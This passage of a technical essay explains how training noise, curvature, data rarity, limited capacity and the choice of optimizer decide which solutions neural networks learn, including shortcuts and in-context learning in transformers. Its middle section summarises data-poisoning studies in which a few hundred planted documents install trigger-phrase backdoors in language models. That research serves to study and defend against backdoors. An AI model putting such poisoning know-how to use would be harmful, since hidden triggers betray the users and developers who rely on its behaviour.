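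However, they chose the scale of the adjustment by checking which values fitted best, so the close match is weak evidence. The theory also doesn't fully cover optimizers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight. In the version published at a 2026 conference, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to plain gradient descent and to cases where the weights settle into a steady distribution.

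*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the connection between the free-energy formula and ordinary training as conjectural, and Levine lists it as a central open question. One difficulty is that the learning coefficient λ isn't always defined during training. In the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, learning pauses on plateaus that have weights with lower loss nearby, so the volume that defines λ doesn't shrink to zero. Levine asks mathematicians to find a replacement for λ and then prove or disprove that it rises each time the loss falls.

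## Why gradient noise makes a small advantage unreliable

Bayesian inference uses all the training data at once, but each step of ordinary training uses only one batch. On average, a loss advantage pushes the weights the same way at every step, while the random choice of examples pushes them in varying directions. Physicists call the steady motion drift and the random spreading diffusion. Drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while diffusion grows only with the square root of that number, so even a tiny advantage eventually outweighs the noise if nothing else changes.

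### How long a small advantage takes to show

Suppose the intended solution has an average advantage of 0.001 nats, but the difference on individual examples has a standard deviation of 1 nat. After n examples, the accumulated advantage is 0.001n and its standard deviation is √n. The two are equal when

n = (1 / 0.001)² = 1,000,000.

One million examples is 1,000 steps at batch size 1,000. Even then, the total has a 16% chance of favouring the shortcut. Reducing this chance to about 0.1% takes nine million examples, and halving the advantage quadruples the number of examples needed in both cases.

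The same average advantage can be much easier or harder to detect, depending on how it is spread over the examples.

| Source of the 0.001-nat advantage | Standard deviation | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats on every example | 0 | 1 |
| 1 nat on one example in 1,000, nothing on the others | 0.032 nats | about 1,000 |
| 1 nat ahead on 50.05% of examples, 1 nat behind on 49.95% | 1 nat | 1,000,000 |

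A background rule with 1% exceptions resembles the middle row. Its gap is 0.056 nats and the standard deviation is 0.46, so 67 examples are enough. By this measure, batch noise hinders learning the bird much less than the weak gradient that remains once the network has learned the background.

This sum adds up loss differences between two finished solutions, whereas training follows gradients. It also treats every example as new. Across fixed training sets of a million examples, the gap would average 0.001 nats with a standard deviation of 0.001, so about one set in six would favour the shortcut. Most of the batch noise cancels over a full pass through the data, but further passes can't correct a gap with the wrong sign. The sum also lets noise accumulate without limit, while in a network the slope of the loss pulls the weights back.

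### Temperature, depth and width

The learning rate cancels out of the simple sum because it multiplies drift and diffusion equally. It matters once the loss is curved. With the constant, uniform noise that the Bayesian account assumes, the weights eventually spend time in each place in proportion to exp(−L/T), where L is the average loss and

T = ησ² / (2B).

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and σ² is the variance of single-example gradients in any one direction. With η = 0.1, B = 32 and σ² = 1, the temperature T is about 0.0016 nats. If two equally wide valleys differ in depth by 0.001 nats, the weights would spend 1.9 times as long in the deeper one as in the shallower one. With a batch size of 320, the ratio would be 600.

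A valley's width also affects the odds, much as volume does in the free-energy formula. If the deeper valley is four times as sharply curved in one direction, it is half as wide, which reduces the odds at batch size 32 from 1.9 to 0.95. In a network, small differences in many directions multiply, so being 10% more sharply curved in each of 100 directions reduces a valley's odds by a factor of 117.

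In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le give the noise scale as ηN/B, where N is the number of training examples. The N appears because they use the total loss instead of the average. For training with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, they divide this scale by 1 − m, so the common setting m = 0.9 makes it ten times as large.

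One experiment trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over a hundredfold range. A balance between the depth and width of minima would produce this pattern, but the experiment didn't measure the shape of the minima. Penalizing large weights also greatly reduced the difference between small-batch and full-batch training.

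### Escaping from a minimum

These odds apply only if the weights can cross between valleys. With uniform noise, the average wait before leaving a valley grows as exp(barrier/T), where the barrier is how much the loss must rise on the way out. For a barrier of 0.01 nats, this factor is about 600 at batch size 32 and about 6 × 10²⁷ at batch size 320. With the larger batch, the weights would almost certainly be in the deeper valley in the long run, but no real training run could last that long.

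Real gradient noise isn't uniform. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, argued that near a minimum its variance is roughly proportional to the curvature in each direction, divided by the batch size. The average wait then grows as

exp[(2B × barrier / η) × (s/h₁ + (1 − s)/h₂)],

where h₁ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, h₂ is the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Because h₁ is inside the exponential, the weights leave sharp minima exponentially faster than flat ones. With uniform noise, sharpness has a much weaker effect.

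Suppose the intended solution is again 0.001 nats deeper than the shortcut but four times as sharp, with a barrier of 0.01 nats on the shortcut's side. If s = 1/2 and the other curvatures are 1, this formula predicts that the weights spend 12% of their time at the intended solution, compared with 49% under uniform noise. At batch size 320, the odds are about 300 to 1 for the intended solution under uniform noise, but nearly 500 million to 1 for the shortcut under this formula. The form of the noise can therefore decide which solution has the long-run advantage, although at that batch size a real run would be too short for either prediction to come true.

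Xie and colleagues timed escapes on a standard test function and in very small networks trained on four datasets, with 100 repetitions per setting. Escape times depended on sharpness, batch size and learning rate as predicted. But they varied sharpness by rescaling the weights, so these tests support the formula for escape times and provide little evidence about how networks choose between different rules. The theory also assumes that the noise is small and that the loss is close to quadratic near the minimum and the top of the barrier.

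Batch noise disappears if a network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) studied keeping the weights moving by adding fresh random errors to the labels at every step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on random batches. They proved that training then approaches a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on curvature. For cross-entropy with randomly flipped labels and a small learning rate η, the penalty is about η/(4B) times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, where B is the batch size. With η = 0.1 and B = 256, ten extra units of curvature cancel a loss advantage of about 0.001 nats.

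In one experiment, an image classifier was trained starting from each of two poor solutions, which classified every training image correctly but reached only 76% and 48% accuracy on test images. When labels were flipped with probability 0.2 during this training, the first run reached the same test accuracy as ordinary training from random weights, and the second came within 1% of it. Noise can therefore move a network away from a bad solution that makes no training errors, but the noise in this experiment came from deliberately altered labels.

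### Whether flatness is the right measure

The results so far suggest that noise favours flat minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that it favours minima where the gradient fluctuates least between batches, which aren't always the flattest. At small learning rates, training with batches approximately minimizes

average loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the batch gradient.

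For deep linear networks with noisy labels, the minimum that training chooses can be worked out exactly. It is the flattest one only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. If the noise is uneven, training favours sharper minima, with no upper limit on their sharpness. Experiments with several kinds of network, including transformers, also produced sharper solutions as the noise became more uneven. In the linear network, switching to full batches stopped the sharpening, which is good evidence that batch noise caused it. Earlier theories of label noise covered networks with a single output, where the noise can't be uneven, so these results don't contradict them.

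In *SGD's Bias*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, johnswentworth (2021) had already argued that the weights drift toward regions with less gradient noise. Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that uneven diffusion doesn't always concentrate particles, since air is no denser in the gaps of a rock pile than in the open room around it. He wondered whether it matters if the noise depends on where a step starts or where it ends. johnswentworth replied with a random walk in which the walker's starting position determines how fast it leaves. If the walker leaves one position twice as fast as it leaves the next, it spends half as much time there. Gradient descent also computes the gradient at the start of each step, so the version where noise depends on the starting point seems to match it more closely.

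For the bird classifier, the preference for low gradient noise favours the intended solution, because a perfect bird rule has almost no gradient on any image, while a calibrated background rule has small gradients on most images and large ones on the exceptions. But with 1% exceptions, a single weight on a feature of size 1, η = 0.1 and B = 32, the extra penalty on the background rule is only about 0.000008 nats, compared with a loss gap of 0.056 nats. More weights would increase this penalty, but memorizing the exceptions would remove most of it.

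Researchers also dispute whether flat minima generalize better at all. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data, then compared them using the loss on a small subset. On handwritten digits, networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of the data all fitted the 1% subset. The network trained only on that subset generalized worst, yet it occupied the largest low-loss region. The solutions that generalized better took up much less volume in the same loss landscape.

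As the dataset grew, almost all the regions shrank, but those of the poorly generalizing solutions shrank faster. More data can therefore favor a better solution by making its region relatively wide, as well as by giving it a lower loss. The volume estimates are rough because they come from 500 random directions and count only points reachable in a straight line from the minimum. The pattern failed in some cases, including modular arithmetic, where training found solutions with smaller volumes than the solutions from larger datasets.

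### Advantages shared by many examples

The table of 0.001-nat advantages represented each example by a single number, but gradients also have directions. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed that networks generalize because similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce each other when training averages them. A change that helps only one example gets no such reinforcement from other examples' gradients.

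Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, describe a training set of four examples. Each example has one feature of its own and one that all four share. Either kind of feature is enough to fit the labels, but the average gradient is four times as large for the shared feature, so gradient descent relies mainly on the shared feature.

They also measured how many examples benefit from a step that follows the gradient of one of them. In a sample of 50,000 photographs, such a step helped tens of examples during much of training. For images of random noise, it usually helped one or two. In AlexNet, an older image network, however, each random image helped about 40 others at the peak. That overall average hid the fact that the first layer had almost no shared gradient, which a breakdown by layer showed.

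An intervention gives stronger evidence. For each update, Chatterjee and Zielinski computed gradients from three small batches and used the median for each weight instead of the mean, which removes large gradients that come from only one batch. When they replaced half the photographs with noise, ordinary training fitted both halves, but the median method learned only the real photographs. It learned nothing when trained on noise alone.

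In shortcut learning, many images share both the bird and the background, so their gradients reinforce both rules. Only the exceptions favour the bird over the background, and if they are rare, a method that filters out weakly supported gradients may discard theirs too. With batches of 256 and 0.1% exceptions, 87% of updates that take the median of three batches would have exceptions in at most one of them.

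### The edge of stability

Using the full training set at every step removes batch noise, but training can still oscillate. With learning rate η, each step along a direction with curvature h multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance grows if ηh exceeds 2. In practice, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η and stays near that value, while the weights jump back and forth without diverging. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

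Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* that training at the edge of stability speeds up learning on some examples and slows it down on others. They trained a small network to separate cars from trucks using full batches, and tracked four groups of 50 images: typical ones, borderline ones, unusual ones with correct labels, and typical ones with wrong labels. They made the unusual images by shifting typical ones far from the class average in a common direction. When training reached the edge, they continued one copy of the network at the same learning rate and another at half that rate, which took the second copy away from the edge for a while.

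With squared error, the copy at the edge learned the unusual and mislabelled images faster and the typical and borderline ones more slowly. A group benefited if its gradient pointed along the most sharply curved direction and did not fade. Shifting the unusual images by the same distance in random directions removed most of their advantage. With cross-entropy, the network soon became confident about the unusual images, so their gradients faded and only the mislabelled images benefited.

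Exceptions to a shortcut also keep large gradients after the network has fitted the other examples, so training at the edge of stability might help the network learn from them faster. Kwag and colleagues did not test this, and the network might only memorize the exceptions faster, as it presumably did with the mislabelled images. The effect they found also appeared with other architectures and optimizers, but weakened as the number of classes grew.

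## Rare examples, limited capacity and the choice of optimizer

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its training loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a behaviour matters on only 1 token in 10,000 and lowers the loss there by 5 nats, for instance by raising the probability of the right token from 0.5% to 74%. The average loss then falls by 5/10,000, or 0.0005 nats per token.

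Gradient noise does little to stop a network from learning such a behaviour. By the same calculation as for the 0.001-nat advantages, the accumulated gain equals its standard deviation after about 10,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch in a large training run. Whether the network learns the behaviour depends more on whether other tokens push the same weights in a different direction, how much the network can store, and how the optimizer turns gradients into steps.

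### Contested and uncontested gains

A gain is contested if the weight change that produces it also raises the loss on other tokens. Because there are so many other tokens, a tiny average increase in their loss is enough to cancel the gain. If a new circuit also fires by mistake on 1% of them and raises the loss by 0.05 nats each time, their average loss rises by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 nats, which cancels the gain. If the circuit fires only where it should, the gradient keeps strengthening it.

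For an uncontested gain, the number of relevant tokens matters more than their share of the data. In plain gradient descent, each relevant token moves the circuit's weights by its gradient times the learning rate, divided by the batch size. The other tokens don't move these weights. The total change from 1,000 relevant tokens is therefore about the same whether a billion or a hundred billion other tokens came in between, provided weight decay hasn't undone it.

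The best evidence for this comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to teach a model an unwanted behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and three seeds per setting. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, and the amount of ordinary text grew in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per weight. A hundred planted documents were too few to teach the behaviour, but 250 were enough at every model size.

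Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If learning the behaviour reduced the loss by 5 nats on each of these tokens, the average loss would fall by about 0.00018 nats for the smallest model and 0.000008 for the largest. The result was almost the same despite this twentyfold difference.

Little else in the training data probably worked against this gain, since ordinary text gives a model no reason to respond to the trigger in any other way. A second experiment supports this reading. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, this time with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The model still wrote English without the trigger and after similar-looking phrases, so the new behaviour hardly disturbed the old ones. When they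 varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen.

Putting many planted examples into the same batch made each example less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on the behaviour. An optimizer that limits the size of each step, as Adam does, would produce this pattern, because ten examples in one batch would move the weights much less than ten examples spread over ten batches.

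These are narrow behaviours, and the study didn't test whether they survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. The number of documents needed also depends on what the model has to learn. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights barely learned a more complex behaviour from 50,000 documents among 100 billion tokens.

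Dilution can also matter when examples are very sparse. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 500 planted examples lost some of their effect as added clean data reduced their average number per batch to below one. With 1,500 planted examples, the effect persisted even among 400,000 clean ones, when each batch contained an average of 0.48 planted examples.

Exceptions to a shortcut are harder to learn than a trigger phrase. Weakening the shortcut to get the exceptions right raises the loss on ordinary examples, at least until the intended circuit works. Gradient starvation has also already weakened the training signal for that circuit.

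Contested gains also seem to be normal in language models after the first part of training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in models with 14 million to 472 million weights. Their measure of interference is

1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / sum of the sizes of those changes.

If one token's loss falls by 1 nat while another's rises by 0.9, the net improvement is 0.1 out of a total change of 1.9, so the interference is about 0.95. Early in training, the loss curves bent abruptly and improvement slowed. Around then, interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone cut the net improvement tenfold. Individual changes in loss also shrank, but this reduced the net improvement only 1.5-fold.

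A new circuit that saves 0.0005 nats on average usually has to develop while most improvements on some tokens raise the loss on others. Mircea and colleagues found that larger models reached a lower loss before their improvement slowed, 2.64 for a model with 7 billion weights compared with 4.05 for the smallest. This is consistent with tokens competing less in larger models, although the interference measure doesn't show whether tokens interfere because the model has run out of capacity.

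### Facts that don't earn their place

When a network's capacity is limited, behaviours compete for it even if their circuits would never interfere directly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A model with 70 million weights, given 320,000 biographies, learned almost none of them when they made up 10–25% of the training tokens. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights, given 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share.

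Training for longer barely helped. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. Under the description-length rule, the benefit of storing these facts should have exceeded the complexity penalty almost at once, because each stored bit of a biography reduces the total loss by about one bit every time the biography appears. But that rule uses a fixed penalty for each bit of complexity. In a model of limited size, the penalty for storing a bit is the loss reduction the model could have achieved by using that capacity for something else, and repeating the whole mixture doesn't lower that penalty.

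Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. The best model of a given size spends each unit of capacity where it lowers the average loss most. They assume that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as

C + A × M^(−α),

where C and A are constants. One more bit of capacity spent on web text then saves α × A × M^(−α−1). A bit spent on a fact saves an amount proportional to how often the fact appears. The fact is worth storing only if its frequency is above a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

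This can reverse the outcome for the behaviour that saves 0.0005 nats. Suppose the behaviour takes 1,000 bits to store, so it saves 0.0000005 nats per bit. If a small model can save 0.0000006 nats per bit by improving on general text, the best use of its capacity leaves the behaviour out. With the value of α that Gu and colleagues measured, 0.283, doubling the capacity divides the saving per bit on general text by about 2.4, to 0.00000025 nats. The best use of the capacity now includes the behaviour, although its loss gap hasn't changed.

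They tested the predicted threshold with 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies. The lowest frequency at which a model reliably recalled a biography was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, reasonably close to the predicted exponent of 1.28. They found a similar pattern for real facts in published models from three families, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency.

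Gu and colleagues also reduced the number of biographies while keeping their share of the mixture fixed. The potential average reduction in loss from learning all the biographies stays about the same, because they still make up the same share of tokens, but the model needs less capacity to achieve it. With all 1.28 million biographies, the model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing when they made up 30% of the mixture or less. Accuracy rose to 23.5% with a random 25% of the biographies and to 37.5% with 50%, but fell back to nearly zero with 62.5%, even though the potential average reduction in loss was about the same.

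The theory describes the best model of a given capacity, not how training proceeds. As the share of biographies fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially, so no experiment can distinguish a model that would never learn the facts from one that would take impossibly long. The thresholds are sharp partly because all the biographies are equally hard to learn. Gu and colleagues expect more gradual transitions in real data, though they found a sharp one when models learned to calculate the slope between two points.

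### Why plain gradient descent is slow on rare classes

Even with enough capacity and no direct conflict, a rare behaviour can take a very long time to learn. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain this with a simple model in which each class (each possible next token, for a language model) has its own weight w and its own loss w²/2. The total loss weights each class by its frequency π, so the gradient for its weight is πw. After t steps of size α, gradient descent has reduced the weight to

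w(t) = (1 − απ)^t × w(0).

Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient component and moves every weight by the same fixed amount, so the step size does not depend on π. The table shows how many steps each method takes to halve an initial error of 1.

| Frequency of the class | Gradient descent, step size 1 | Sign descent, steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 1% | 69 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 50 |

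A larger step size doesn't solve the problem. With a step size above 4, the weight of the 50% class would overshoot further at every step, and even at 4 the rarest class takes about 1,700 steps.

Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, behaves much like sign descent because it divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on both common and rare tokens. They reproduced the difference with images by starting from ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 examples each, and adding about 10,000 new classes with five examples each. Half the data then came from rare classes, and gradient descent made almost no progress on that half.

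The image experiment used the full dataset at every step, so batch noise wasn't the cause. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent, as one would expect if frequency were the problem. But rarity alone doesn't slow gradient descent down. If the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, a step that fits one example barely affects the others, and gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast.

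Adam only partly removes the effect of rarity. Suppose a token appears in one batch out of k and nothing else affects its weights. If its gradient is g when it appears, its average gradient is g/k. Adam divides by the root mean square gradient, which is g/√k, so the average step is 1/√k of the normal size. In batches of 1,000 tokens, a token with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 appears in about one batch in ten, so its weights move at about a third of normal speed. In batches of 500,000 tokens, it appears about 50 times per batch, and the slowdown disappears.

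This help also depends on the rare behaviour using weights that common tokens don't use. Adam adjusts the step for each weight rather than for each example, so common tokens largely determine the size and direction of the step for any weight they share with the rare behaviour.

### Adam and simple features

The same adjustment can speed up the learning of an intended feature when a shortcut has shrunk its gradient. In the two-weight model of the background and the bird, sign descent moves the bird's weight at the same speed whether its gradient is 0.5 or 0.02. If the bird's signal is a tenth as strong, learning takes ten times as long with sign descent, compared with a hundred times as long with gradient descent.

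Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between optimizers in two-layer networks in *The Rich and the Simple*. In their data, a straight boundary based on one coordinate separates two classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and also uses a second coordinate. They proved that gradient descent turns every unit towards the first coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. Sign descent takes a full-sized step along the second coordinate even when the gradient there is small, so it learns a bent boundary. The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss, but experiments with ordinary cross-entropy gave similar boundaries.

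They also trained networks on handwritten digits with a corner patch whose colour matched the label. When they swapped the patch colours in the test images, the network trained with Adam got 86% right and the one trained with stochastic gradient descent got 66.6%. Adam also did better on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds and three other standard shortcut datasets.

In one version of Shah and colleagues' stacked digits and photographs, the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time, giving a loss gap of about 0.20 nats. Worst-group accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with gradient descent, so Adam helped, but both networks still relied mostly on the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 84.7% and 71.0%, which shows that both networks had learned a good deal about the photographs and that the one trained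 with Adam had learned more. Vasudeva and colleagues don't conclude that Adam is always preferable, since a bias towards simple rules can improve accuracy on new data from the same source.

### When Muon helps the shortcut

Muon goes further than Adam in treating features equally. It splits the gradient of each weight matrix into directions, each linking a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output, and gives them all the same size. In the deep linear example with a background of strength 4 and a bird of strength 1, gradient descent learned the background first. With an idealized version of Muon, both responses grow at the same rate until each reaches its own strength. This takes time proportional to the square root of the strength, so the network finishes learning the bird in half the time it needs for the background.

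Whether Muon does better than stochastic gradient descent depends on which feature is stronger. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained small image networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position also indicated the label. Either the digit's shape or the pixel was enough to classify every training image, so the loss gap was zero. They varied the pixel's brightness and tested the networks on digits without it. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

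This happens because gradient descent learns features roughly one at a time, strongest first. If the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, so the network relies on it before the pixel has much influence. Muon learns both from the start, so the network comes to rely on the pixel despite its weak signal. If the pixel is bright, gradient descent learns it first and neglects the digit, so learning both from the start makes Muon favour the digit more than gradient descent does.

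At one pixel brightness, when the pixel pointed to the wrong digit, the network trained by gradient descent mostly followed the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon on the same data mostly followed the pixel. The gradient descent network's preference was stable over 100 epochs. Yet a simple classifier could recover both features perfectly from either network's last hidden layer, so both networks had learned both features but weighted them differently.

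Dragutinović and colleagues also included the pixel in only 90% or 95% of the training images. With the remaining images, a network that uses the digit has a training loss about 0.23 or 0.12 nats lower than one that relies on the pixel alone. All three optimizers then reached almost perfect accuracy on digits without a pixel. When the pixel contradicted the digit, gradient descent still did better with faint pixels and worse with bright ones. Adam, too, could do worse than gradient descent when the pixel was faint. These comparisons use the highest accuracy reached during training, and a developer without such test images wouldn't know when to stop training to get it.

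Earlier results in Muon's favour fit this explanation because they involve strong shortcuts or rare information. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues used images of digits in which colour was the dominant signal and matched the label 99% of the time. Muon learned the digits that broke this pattern much sooner than two comparable optimizers did, and its advantage was largest early in training. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that Muon also learned rare facts better than Adam did. They attribute this to weight matrices storing facts as separate associations, which Muon updates at similar rates however often each fact appears.

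Equal treatment has a drawback when many examples share one rule. Under gradient descent, the shared rule gets a larger gradient than separate solutions for each case, and Muon removes much of that advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3, then tested them on steps of −2. The transformer trained with gradient descent did almost as well on the new step as on +2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. But gradient descent also failed when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalization, or added feedforward layers. Standard language models use all three, so gradient descent's advantage on this task may not carry over to them.

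## Memorizing circuits and in-context circuits in transformers

In most of the examples so far, the intended solution had a training loss lower than or equal to its rival's. Small transformers trained on many tasks can learn the intended solution, a general method, even when its training loss is higher. They learn it first, and often use it for a long time before switching to memorizing the tasks, which fits the training data slightly better. The loss gap is negative throughout, so it can't explain why the general method comes first.

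### Two ways to use a context

A language model can often continue a pattern from a few worked examples in its input without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. In in-weights learning, the model answers from associations stored in its weights during training. To study how networks come to rely on one or the other, researchers train transformers on fixed sets of tasks and vary the number of distinct tasks in the set, called the task diversity.

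Suppose each task is an urn of red and blue balls, and the network has to predict the next draw from the earlier ones. The training data come from two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%. A network can memorize both urns, infer from the draws which one they came from, and predict the next draw using that urn's proportions. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues call this the memorizing predictor in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). Their generalizing predictor ignores the training urns and estimates the share of red balls from the draws alone. After r red balls in n draws, its estimate is (r + 1)/(n + 2).

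After eight red balls in ten draws, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of almost exactly 80% and the generalizing predictor gives it 75%. If the balls come from the 80% urn, the generalizing predictor's expected loss on the next draw is 0.007 nats higher. But if a new urn has 60% red balls, then after 60 red balls in 100 draws the generalizing predictor gives red 59.8%, while the memorizing predictor still gives it 80%, which adds about 0.10 nats to its expected loss.

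Adding training urns makes memorizing them harder and less useful. With thousands of urns, one is nearly always close to the estimate from the draws, so the memorizing and in-context predictors give almost the same answers.

### Diversity thresholds and fading abilities

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used linear regression instead of urns. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how an output depended on an input, with some noise. The network saw up to 16 input-output pairs and predicted each output from the pairs before it. Here the memorizing predictor averages the lists from the training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a new list to the pairs while keeping its numbers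 small.

With up to about 64 tasks, the trained networks behaved like the memorizing predictor. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks brought networks closer to that predictor. Above the threshold, more training brought them closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and adding capacity to a small network raised it.

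*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan et al., 2023) showed that a network can also lose in-context learning after acquiring it. The 12-layer transformers saw eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters. To test for copying, Singh and colleagues randomly relabelled the characters in each test sequence as 0 or 1.

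Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. The decline was slower with more characters or a wider network. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, which suggests that copying needs a smaller weight norm than memorizing.

### A formula for the switch

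Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as weighing evidence between the two predictors. They trained transformers in three settings: urns, linear regression, and a classification task in which the network labels a noisy copy of an item from its context. Except very early in training, the networks' outputs were close to one predictor or a mixture of the two. The formula for this mixture is

output = p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction,

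where p = 1/(1 + exp(−η)) and

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is the generalizing predictor's training loss minus the memorizing predictor's, which is the loss gap with its sign reversed. ΔK is the memorizing predictor's extra complexity. To calculate it, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs, raised each file size in bits to a power β, subtracted the generalizing predictor's result from the memorizing predictor's, and multiplied the difference by ln 2.

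An ideal Bayesian learner would gain ΔL nats of evidence from every example, as in the description-length rule. Networks use data less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power of training time. If the excess loss after n steps is proportional to n^(−α), its sum over N steps grows as N^(1−α). The formula uses this sum to set the effective number of examples.

The formula's only fitted parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the outputs of networks from 11 training runs at some combinations of task diversity and training time, then tested the formula on other combinations. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes. In linear regression, the formula's predictions accounted for nearly all the variation in the networks' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97. In classification, the average agreement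 was 0.92, and for the urns the average rank correlation was 0.97.

Memorizing takes over when η reaches zero, at

N* = [ΔK / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔK = 100 nats and ΔL = 0.1 nats. Memorizing then takes over after a million steps. Halving its loss advantage to 0.05 nats delays this to four million steps. If the learner used every example fully (α = 0), memorizing would take over after 1,000 and 2,000 steps, respectively. Diminishing returns from training therefore greatly delay the effect of a small loss advantage.

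Adding tasks raises ΔK and lowers ΔL, so N* should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this with the urns, although the last two switches they measured deviated from the predicted curve.

The formula also predicts a rapid switch. In the example, p rises from 1% to 99% between about 910,000 and 1.09 million steps. The networks' behaviour did change most abruptly near the predicted boundary.

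Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted value of β fell as width increased. If the two compressed files have 10,000 and 1,000 bits, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts ΔK from 47 to 17 nats, and with α = 0.5, memorizing then takes over about eight times sooner. But β is fitted to the trained networks, so its fall describes the effect of width without explaining it. The derivation also treats γ as a constant, even though γ by definition depends on a predictor's own loss.

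*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar trade-off based on the free-energy formula, using the local learning coefficient to measure complexity. Its two-layer networks ended up memorizing when trained on up to 128 regression tasks, and using ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks first moved towards ridge regression, then turned back towards memorizing.

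The learning coefficient of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks. It passed the coefficient for ridge regression at about the task diversity where this detour began, as it should if the explanation is right. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly levelled off, perhaps because the networks only approximated the memorizing predictor. The comparison is qualitative because the learning coefficient can be measured only for trained networks, not for the ideal predictors.

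### A race between circuits

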